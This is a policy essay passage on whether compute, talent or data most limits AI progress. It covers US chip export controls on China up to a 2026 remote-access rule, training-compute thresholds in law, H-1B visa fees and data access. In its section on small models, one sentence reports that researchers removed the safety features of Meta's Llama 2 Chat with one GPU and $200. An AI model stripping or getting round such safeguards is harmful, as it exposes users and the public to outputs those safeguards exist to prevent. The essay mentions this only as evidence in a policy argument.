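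AIwire reported that the European Commission has launched a "Resource for AI Science in Europe". It's unclear whether British or EU officials surveyed researchers before making these plans. CSET's US survey can't substitute for surveys of British and EU researchers, who may have very different access to grants and computers. Officials could ask their own researchers CSET's question about government resources. The answers would be more useful if respondents had to divide a fixed sum between grants, compute, data and staff, since officials will have to divide the real budget too.

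## Chip export controls and the case for governing compute

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Supporters of such controls argue that compute contributes more to AI progress than any other input, or that it is the easiest input to control, whether or not it contributes most. Researchers' opinions about what drives progress matter mainly for the first argument.

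### Most important, or easiest to control?

IAPS makes the first argument in its essay on compute, which compares compute to oil and calls it the most important input into the most important emerging technology. Much of its evidence is that AI companies spend far more on compute than on anything else, and that no company working towards AGI has ever had enough of it. This shows that the companies expect to gain a lot from more compute, but spending is a poor measure of importance, since airlines spend more on fuel than on pilots but need both to fly.

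Sastry and colleagues make the second argument. They also think compute matters a lot for the most capable models, and point out that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. They concede that their focus on deep learning, which needs more compute than some other AI techniques, biases them towards finding compute important. But their case for governing compute needs only the weaker claim that nobody can build a frontier model without a lot of it.

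The second argument supports export controls better than it supports public computing programmes such as NAIRR, because taking away a necessary input can stop a project even if adding more of it would achieve little.

### What makes compute easy to control

Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute. The first is detectability. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs permits and a very large power connection. A government could still miss a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding one doesn't reveal what its computers are doing.

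Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip that is busy with one company's calculations can't also do another's. Data and algorithms lack this property because people can copy them at almost no cost. A company can keep a training method secret, but once it publishes the method, withdrawing the paper won't remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

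Third, officials can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed and memory. A country's talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs. A few governments could therefore restrict most of the world's supply. Data has no similar bottleneck because millions of people and companies produce it.

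The table gives the ratings from Sastry and colleagues.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and several are debatable. But the last column helps explain why Sastry and colleagues want governments to act before a model exists. Thieves can copy a finished model, and anyone who has it can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

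Controls on AI chips also affect little other computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and a far smaller share of all chips.

### Controlling compute when talent matters more

Suppose the researchers who rank talent first are right. In Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort, give labour a weight of 0.8 and compute only 0.2, and let both start at 1. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output is:

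Y = 1 / (0.2/K + 0.8/L)

Halving labour (L) then reduces output by 44%, while halving compute (K) reduces it by only 17%. Researchers surveyed in this imaginary country should rank talent first. But if a foreign government cut off 90% of the country's compute, output would fall by 64%, and if it cut off 99%, by 95%. That government would have no comparable way to remove 90% of the country's researchers.

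The argument from ease of control works only if compute is hard to replace, though compute need not be the most important input. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute, losing 99% of compute would reduce output by just 29%. It is safe to assume that compute is necessary for training a frontier model, which takes an enormous number of operations however good the staff are. That assumption is less safe for finding better methods, since nobody knows how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

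The example also shows a limit of surveys about shortages. In CSET's survey, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute. That answer reflects the compute they had and doesn't show what they would do if they lost most of it. Losing an input may do more damage than losing any other, even if few people currently lack it.

### US controls on China since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first broad controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It began to require licences for sending advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, which made it harder for China to produce its own substitutes.

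The bureau wrote that it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain the chips "or further develop AI" for uses contrary to US interests. It was concerned about nuclear weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance, and described the advanced systems as "enabled by advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). The bureau treated chips as necessary, but did not claim that they contribute more to Chinese AI than researchers or data do.

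The 2022 rule restricted talent as well as hardware, requiring Americans to get a licence for certain work that helped China develop or produce advanced chips. But the new chip controls exempted "deemed exports", which occur when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national, such as a Chinese engineer working in California.

A year later, the bureau extended the licence requirements to more countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) gave a more explicit reason involving AI: "Advanced AI models, trained on advanced computing ICs", could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. This argument, too, assumes only that developers need the chips.

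In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule also covered the weights (trained parameters) of certain AI models, so it would have applied to a product of compute as well as compute itself. The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

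The administration then loosened the controls on China. Since January 15, 2026, the bureau has considered some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough supply. That condition makes sense if officials care about how much compute the United States has relative to China.

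Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without importing any. For example, the Singapore company Megaspeed sells them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that cloud access was a potential loophole in the controls.

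The bureau responded with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau also saw a risk that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would pass advanced chips on, so it began to require licences for sending them to those countries, with an exception for many US companies.

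"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 30% of their maximum speed, these chips would take nearly three years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. They could still run many small experiments, so the rule should do more to prevent large training runs than to prevent research into better methods.

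The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in other countries. This official explanation includes no claim about what drives AI. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster describe the broader aim of the controls since 2022 as limiting Chinese companies' access to "the compute needed to develop and deploy frontier AI models". Members of Congress want to go further. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, and that one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

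### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use compute to decide which models need extra oversight. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law on frontier AI set a threshold of 10²⁶. With the chip speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues assume, 10²⁶ operations would take about 94 million H100-hours and cost around $520 million, so a threshold this high exempts almost everyone except the largest companies. Lawmakers can support such a threshold because they think training compute gives a rough early indication of what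 a model can do, even if they don't believe that compute matters more than talent. That indication becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need less than 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

### What DeepSeek's founder said about chips

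Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. ChinaTalk later translated the interview.

Liang also estimated that China's best developers needed about four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same results. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. So although he named chips as the problem, he believed that better methods could have helped as much as having four times as many chips. He said that innovation in China more generally was held back by a lack of confidence and of knowledge about how to organise talented people, rather than by a lack of capital.

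These are statements by an interested party, not survey data. Chinese companies may exaggerate their need for chips to persuade Washington that the controls are hurting customers of American firms, or to get more help from Beijing. They also have a reason to play down shortages to investors. Liang's comment is more believable because he was admitting a weakness and also described problems with methods and organisation. Still, one founder's account can't show what limits Chinese AI researchers in general. CSET's survey can't show it either, because the controls did not restrict its US respondents' access to chips.

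### Do controls encourage efficient methods?

One objection to export controls is that chip shortages will make Chinese developers more inventive. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution and quoted by IAPS, argued that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that China will be in a strong position once it can combine efficient algorithms with its own advanced chips. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, which in late 2024 matched GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost.

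IAPS accepts that the controls have led some Chinese companies to focus on efficiency, but argues that if having less compute were an advantage overall, countries would tax chip imports and companies would sell their chips. Instead, companies use efficient methods to train larger models and serve more customers.

DeepSeek-V3 is also weaker evidence for Villasenor's view than it seems. It came out 21 months after GPT-4. If each year algorithms became three times as efficient and a dollar bought 49% more chip performance, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen about 14-fold in that time. DeepSeek's engineers did have to use H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 controls. They may therefore have been more inventive than the price suggests, but a tenfold saving can be explained without chip scarcity.

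Efficiency gains do limit how long controls can keep a capability out of reach. The Epoch AI figures that IAPS cites give the United States about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, a fivefold difference. Suppose the same ratio applied to the two countries' largest training runs. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold in both countries, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and China's delay would be:

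ln 5 / ln 15 = 1.61 / 2.71 ≈ 0.59 years

That is about seven months. Reducing China's compute by another factor of ten would add only ten months. The delay could be longer if new algorithms work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, or if Chinese researchers can't copy American methods. It could be shorter if Chinese companies rent many chips abroad, because the capacity figures count computers by location. The calculation also leaves out the effect of controls on how many customers a company can serve and how many AI agents it can run, both of which they reduce.

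In the long run, controls may also speed up China's efforts to build a supply chain without American technology. Sastry and colleagues call this decoupling, and warn that it would weaken the concentration that makes compute governable. When the Chinese company Huawei released phones with a relatively advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, some critics took it as a sign that decoupling was already happening. Defenders of the controls answer that China had been trying to become independent long before 2022. Both could be right, since a country can have a longstanding plan and still spend more on it after losing its supplier.

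### Small models and research that needs little compute

Controls on large amounts of compute can't cover every dangerous or militarily useful system. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, at least 100 times fewer than GPT-4, yet predicted protein structures better than people could. In another case, researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that such systems, including specialised military AI, need other kinds of regulation.

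Limiting compute may not serve all the official reasons for the US chip controls. It can slow frontier models, which need huge amounts of compute. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's concerns in 2022 also included drones, electronic warfare and the surveillance of citizens, and some AI for these purposes could run on modest hardware. The controls may therefore slow China's best language models more than the military systems they were meant to prevent.

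CSET similarly warned that restricting compute abroad might constrain some types of AI research but have less effect on others. In The Hill, Musser named the October 2022 controls and used the survey to argue that policies focused on compute might be less effective than many people had assumed.

Musser's point is sound if the goal is to slow Chinese AI research as a whole, because a ban on H100s will hardly affect a Chinese group that studies crop diseases with four gaming cards. The point is much weaker if the goal is to slow frontier models, which only a few companies develop. In that case, leaving most researchers alone may even be an advantage, because the controls do less harm to useful science.

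Sastry and colleagues discuss a way to make controls narrower still. Chipmakers could limit how fast a chip communicates with chips outside a small approved group. Buyers could then use the chips for small projects but could not link thousands of them to train a frontier model efficiently. The idea needs more research, and the limit would have to withstand engineers with a strong incentive to defeat it.

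### Did surveys of researchers influence the controls?

CSET published its results in April 2023, six months after the first controls, so those controls can't have been a response to the results. Musser later used the results to criticise the policy, but the bureau expanded the controls in October 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2023 rule that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, which bring in industry experts, and had received 43 relevant public comments on 78 topics. The comments it discusses at the start of the rule are mostly about complexity, costs to companies and how much warning exporters should get. One reason the bureau gave for acting quickly in 2022 was that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

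Neither the reasons given at the start of the 2022 rule nor the 2026 announcement mentions a survey of AI researchers. Surveys may still have influenced officials who didn't cite them, but there is no direct evidence of this. The belief that compute is central could also have reached the government through Ben Buchanan, who wrote CSET's paper on the AI triad and was already working in the Biden administration before CSET's survey and the first controls.

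The bureau is accepting public comments on the remote-access rule until January 19, 2027. The most useful survey evidence would come from people who train models in the affected data centres, and would include what they could still do with fewer than 760 H100s.

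## Immigration, training and data policy

Many of the researchers CSET surveyed in 2022 lacked skilled colleagues or usable data. Restricting a rival country's access to chips does not help domestic researchers with these shortages. A government can help by admitting more people from abroad, training more of its own or making data easier to obtain. Immigration is probably the fastest of these, since a foreign researcher can start work soon after getting a visa.

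### Where AI researchers would move

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019. It went to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) completed it. Of these, 209 lived in the United States and 54 in the UK, while no other country had more than 25. Compared with non-respondents, respondents were more likely to work in academia and had weaker citation records.

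Respondents named each country where they thought they were more than 25% likely to take a job or study in the next three years. They also ticked any of seven listed problems that seriously hindered high-quality AI research where they lived.

| Country | Researchers elsewhere with a greater than 25% chance of moving there | Residents who called visas a serious problem for AI research |
|---|---|---|
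| United States | 58% | 69% |
| UK | 35% | 44% |
| Canada | 28% | 29% |
| Switzerland | 25% | 10% to 18% |
| France | 16% | 10% to 18% |

Complaints about visas were most common in the countries researchers most wanted to move to, which makes sense because strict visa rules do little harm in a country few researchers want to enter. Only the US figure is fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The margin for Canada, which had 22 residents in the survey, is about 19 points.

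The question didn't list a lack of chips or data as an option, so the 69% doesn't show that visas held back American AI research more than either of those did. Besides visas, the options were three kinds of funding, too few top researchers and labs, a weak start-up scene and the political climate. People answered only about the country where they worked, so the question also missed anyone whom a visa refusal had kept out of the United States.

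Many respondents were open to moving abroad. Among US residents, 37% said they had no more than a 25% chance of moving to any one country, the highest share anywhere. If the other 63% judged their chances correctly, at least 16% of the US group would have left by late 2022. Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their data can't show whether that happened, and the pandemic must have disrupted many plans.

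When respondents selected the factors that mattered in deciding whether to move, 91% chose professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate and 60% friends or family. Easy immigration or incentives to move ranked fifth, at 47%. Immigration difficulties in their current country ranked last, at 24%, though 40% of US residents whose first degree came from another country, a rough proxy for non-citizens, chose this factor.

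Easier visas should therefore help most in countries that already have good jobs to offer. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest that China's difficulty was instead its limited professional, cultural and political appeal.

### What a country needs to build a talent pool

In another 2019 survey, CSET asked people who had written AI dissertations at top-ranked US universities between 2014 and 2018 to rank five resources that help a country build its AI talent pool. CSET put this question to a random half of the 254 respondents, and some skipped it, so the results rest on at most about 127 answers.

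A strong university and research system ranked highest, with 77% of respondents putting it first or second. Respondents most often put government research funding third, domestic science and technology education fourth, and policies and culture friendly to foreign talent last. They disagreed most about a strong private sector, which 30% put last.

Respondents in each group favoured the sector they worked in. More than 75% of academics put government funding in their top three, compared with 50% of people in companies. A strong private sector was in the top three for 46% of academics and 71% of people in companies.

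The low rank for openness to foreigners can be reconciled with the 69% who complained about US visas. CSET asked what any country needs, and a country without good universities would attract few foreign researchers however friendly it was. The United States already has good universities, so visas could still be what holds it back.

### The White House economists' case for talent

The Council of Economic Advisers published its *AI Talent Report* in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It pointed out that discussions of US capacity usually focus on chips, data centres and electricity, although AI also depends on people with rare skills. It argued that demand for these people was outgrowing supply, that much of the supply came from abroad, and that China was catching up.

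According to the Council, job postings for AI software skills grew by an average of 31.7% a year between 2015 and 2022, while relevant doctorates grew by 2.9% and bachelor's and master's degrees by just over 8%. Non-citizens earned 59% of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022, compared with about 20% in other subjects. China awarded 65% more science and engineering doctorates than the United States in 2018 and 99% more in 2022. The share of NeurIPS authors working for US companies fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the Chinese share rose from 11% to 28%.

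The evidence of a shortage is weaker than it looks. The Council also says that postings rose by 257% between 2015 and 2023, which is about 17% a year. Growth of 31.7% a year would have multiplied them almost sevenfold by 2022, so either postings roughly halved in 2023 or the average comes from very uneven years. At 17% a year, postings still outgrew degrees, but by much less. Pay is a more direct sign of a shortage, and the Council cites a survey in which AI professionals' salaries rose by 10% to 13% between 2021 and 2022. US consumer prices rose by about 8% that year, so most of the increase only matched inflation.

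Degrees are also a poor measure of talent. The Council itself notes that people with suitable training can switch to AI from fields such as finance. It estimates that the United States has half as many science and engineering doctorates as China but produces 90% more top AI researchers.

The Council writes that over half of the non-citizen AI PhDs who left the United States cited immigration issues as relevant to their decision. Zwetsloot and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same CSET survey, report that 33% of those who left called the US immigration system highly relevant, compared with 58% for job opportunities and 57% for family and friends. Both accounts can be accurate, because "relevant" includes weaker answers than "highly relevant". But the second account suggests that easier visas would have kept only some of these people.

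The Council also reports that 60% of non-citizen AI PhDs in the United States had immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of those in other countries. This comparison has a similar weakness, because some of the people who left may have chosen a country for its easy immigration rules. That would make the gap larger than the one a random newcomer would face.

### US visas and research funding since 2025

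US visa policy has since become stricter. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners for several years. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000, as Raymond reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). The fee didn't apply to foreigners already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs, and few employers have paid it.

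A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee in June 2026 as a tax that Congress had never authorised, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. A California judge also threw out the policies for implementing the fee, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. In September, while the government appealed, Trump extended the order imposing the fee for another year (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, 2026).

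The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a permanent version of the fee, charging $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap, including petitions for people with advanced US degrees. It would probably cover many of the students whom the first order spared. Universities would mostly avoid the fee, because US law exempts them from the cap. A frontier lab could easily afford it, since it is about the price of three or four H100s in 2024, but a small start-up might hire someone else or leave the job unfilled.

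Even without the fee, many applicants fail to get an H-1B visa. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) puts the recent odds of winning the lottery at less than 30%. Foreign science graduates can work for up to three years before they need the visa, but someone with a 30% chance in each of three yearly lotteries would lose all three about a third of the time.

The government is replacing the random lottery with weighted selection, and the Atlantic Council wants the weights to favour AI skills. It also recommends higher caps, longer work permits for new PhDs and a special visa for AI innovators. Its commission included people from Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic, companies that all have an interest in hiring from abroad.

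One of its arguments is that 60% of US start-ups on a 2025 list of leading AI companies had foreign-born founders. This figure overstates immigrants' share of founders if companies were counted for having just one foreign-born founder. With three founders per company, 60% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder even if only about 26% of all founders were immigrants, though that would still be a substantial contribution.

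Research funding affects talent more slowly, partly by paying for doctoral students. Over the past year, NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that this budget was the same in 2026 as in 2024, but that NSF's six traditional research directorates, including the one that covers computer science, together lost 16%. A newer directorate for technology and partnerships gained 46%.

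The administration still supports AI research, but *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) also reports that overall federal research funding is likely to fall in 2027. If it does, scientists will have more AI tools but less money for people to use them. Congress could still decide otherwise. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators, unlike their House counterparts, have proposed a modest increase for NSF ahead of a December 11 deadline.

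### How other countries recruit

Other governments have tried to make moving easier. Canada processes visas for some highly skilled workers in two weeks, and the United Arab Emirates lets skilled foreigners sponsor themselves, so they don't depend on one employer. China has introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers and offers incentives to Chinese nationals who return after studying abroad.

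China's incentives for returning nationals will probably do more to attract AI talent than its new visa. In the survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 53% of respondents with a first degree from China put their chance of moving there above 25%, while researchers from elsewhere showed much less interest. The Council of Economic Advisers also found that China gains AI talent largely from Chinese students who earn a doctorate in the United States and then go home. A US policy that makes it harder for these graduates to stay could therefore help China recruit them.

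None of these countries has published evidence comparable to a trial, in which some applicants get a fast visa and similar ones don't. People who move to Canada after a two-week wait might have moved there even if the wait had been six months.

### Two different shortages of data

Governments can make more data available by publishing datasets, changing privacy rules or creating exceptions to copyright. Which of these helps depends on what kind of data researchers lack.

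Many CSET respondents who lacked data probably needed particular records, such as labelled medical scans or recordings of a rare language. Frontier labs need enormous amounts of good text and, increasingly, examples written by experts. If a hospital released 2,000 scans, each with a 300-word report, it could make a medical researcher's project possible, but the 600,000 words of reports would be less than a millionth of the text OpenAI gathered for GPT-3.

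| Policy | Researcher who needs labelled scans | Frontier lab that needs more good text |
|---|---|---|
| Publish government datasets | Helps if they cover the right disease | Helps a little |
| Let approved researchers analyse private records on secure computers | Helps a lot | Hardly helps |
| Allow training on copyrighted work | Hardly helps | Helps a lot |

The US government has concentrated on public datasets. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration aims to create the largest and best scientific datasets in the world. Its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is meant to make federal scientific data usable for AI through the national laboratories. But the Atlantic Council lists cuts to statistical agencies among the obstacles to obtaining data, along with companies' control of their own data and uncertainty about the rules.

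Privacy rules are harder to change because they protect patients and others whose records researchers want. A hospital can remove names, but a rare diagnosis combined with an age and a postcode may still identify someone. It is safer to keep the records on the hospital's computers and let approved researchers run their programs there. Synthetic data, which imitates the statistical patterns in real records, can also help, but it may leave out the unusual cases that researchers most need.

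US copyright law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, which courts apply case by case. As of late 2026, courts had not settled whether fair use covers training generative AI. The answer can depend on whether a developer bought or pirated its copies, and on whether the model's output competes with the originals. By contrast, a 2019 EU directive lets research organisations mine text and data they can lawfully access, and lets companies do so unless the owner opts out.

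A copyright exception makes copying legal but doesn't require anyone to share their files. Ana, the speech researcher in the earlier example, still couldn't use the broadcaster's archive if the broadcaster refused her access. To help researchers like her, a government could pay the performers for permission or fund new recordings. This would cost more than changing a law, but it would address the shortage.

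### Why governments may still choose compute

Officials who accept that talent or data is scarcer than compute may still prefer to buy chips, because a ministry can order GPUs this year, count them and announce how many researchers will use them. In The Hill, Musser recommended higher caps on skilled immigration in the short term and education and workforce programmes in the medium term, but he expected politicians to hesitate over both.

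Governments hesitate to rely on training because it is slow. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 is unlikely to finish before 2032. Immigration is quick, and issuing more visas costs the government little, but many voters object to it, whereas few see a university's new GPUs as a threat to their jobs. Trump defended his H-1B fee by saying that employers had used the programme to replace Americans with cheaper, less skilled workers.

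The delay matters even when training is the better investment. Suppose one programme buys chips that bring one unit of benefit a year for five years, starting next year. Another spends the same money on doctorates that bring one unit a year for 30 years, starting in year six. The doctorates bring six times as much benefit in total, but a minister who leaves after four years will have seen four units from the chips and none from the doctorates.

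If AI systems keep taking over research tasks, a student who starts a degree this year may graduate into a very different job, and today's estimate of a 30-year benefit from training could be far too high. That possibility makes quick measures such as visas more attractive relative to new degree programmes.

### Does talent follow compute?

Supporters of public compute can answer that buying chips also helps attract talent, because good researchers go where they can run their experiments. The Council of Economic Advisers argued that programmes such as NAIRR draw capable people into AI and make the United States more attractive to foreigners. The Atlantic Council adds that a shortage of compute at universities slows the training of people whom companies later hire.

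The argument is plausible for researchers who train large models, since heavy users of compute in CSET's 2022 survey were more likely than others to name it as an important reason for leaving academia. Most academics didn't consider it a major reason.

Evidence suggests that compute is one of many things people consider when choosing a job. In a CSET survey cited by Zwetsloot and colleagues, PhD students at leading US AI universities often rated growth opportunities, colleagues, research interests, technical challenges and location as extremely important. Compute could still matter to them as part of a good research opportunity or an interesting technical challenge. The survey also leaves unclear how much pay matters, since people may be reluctant to admit that it does. The Atlantic Council says that universities struggle to hire staff because of funding cuts and better-paid jobs in industry.

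Migration preferences also count against a simple version of the argument. In 2019, more respondents saw Switzerland as a likely destination than China, even though China had far more computing power. Companies also sometimes expand where researchers already live. Pavithran reports that Alphabet and other technology companies have moved to expand in India as US immigration rules change. A company with enough money can provide compute, or remote access to it, almost anywhere its researchers live.

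Researchers could measure this more directly by asking people to choose between hypothetical jobs that differ in salary, GPUs, colleagues, freedom to publish and visa terms. If a typical academic would give up $50,000 a year in salary for 100 more GPUs, public compute would be a powerful way to keep academics at universities. If the figure were only $5,000, spending the same money on salaries would keep more of them.
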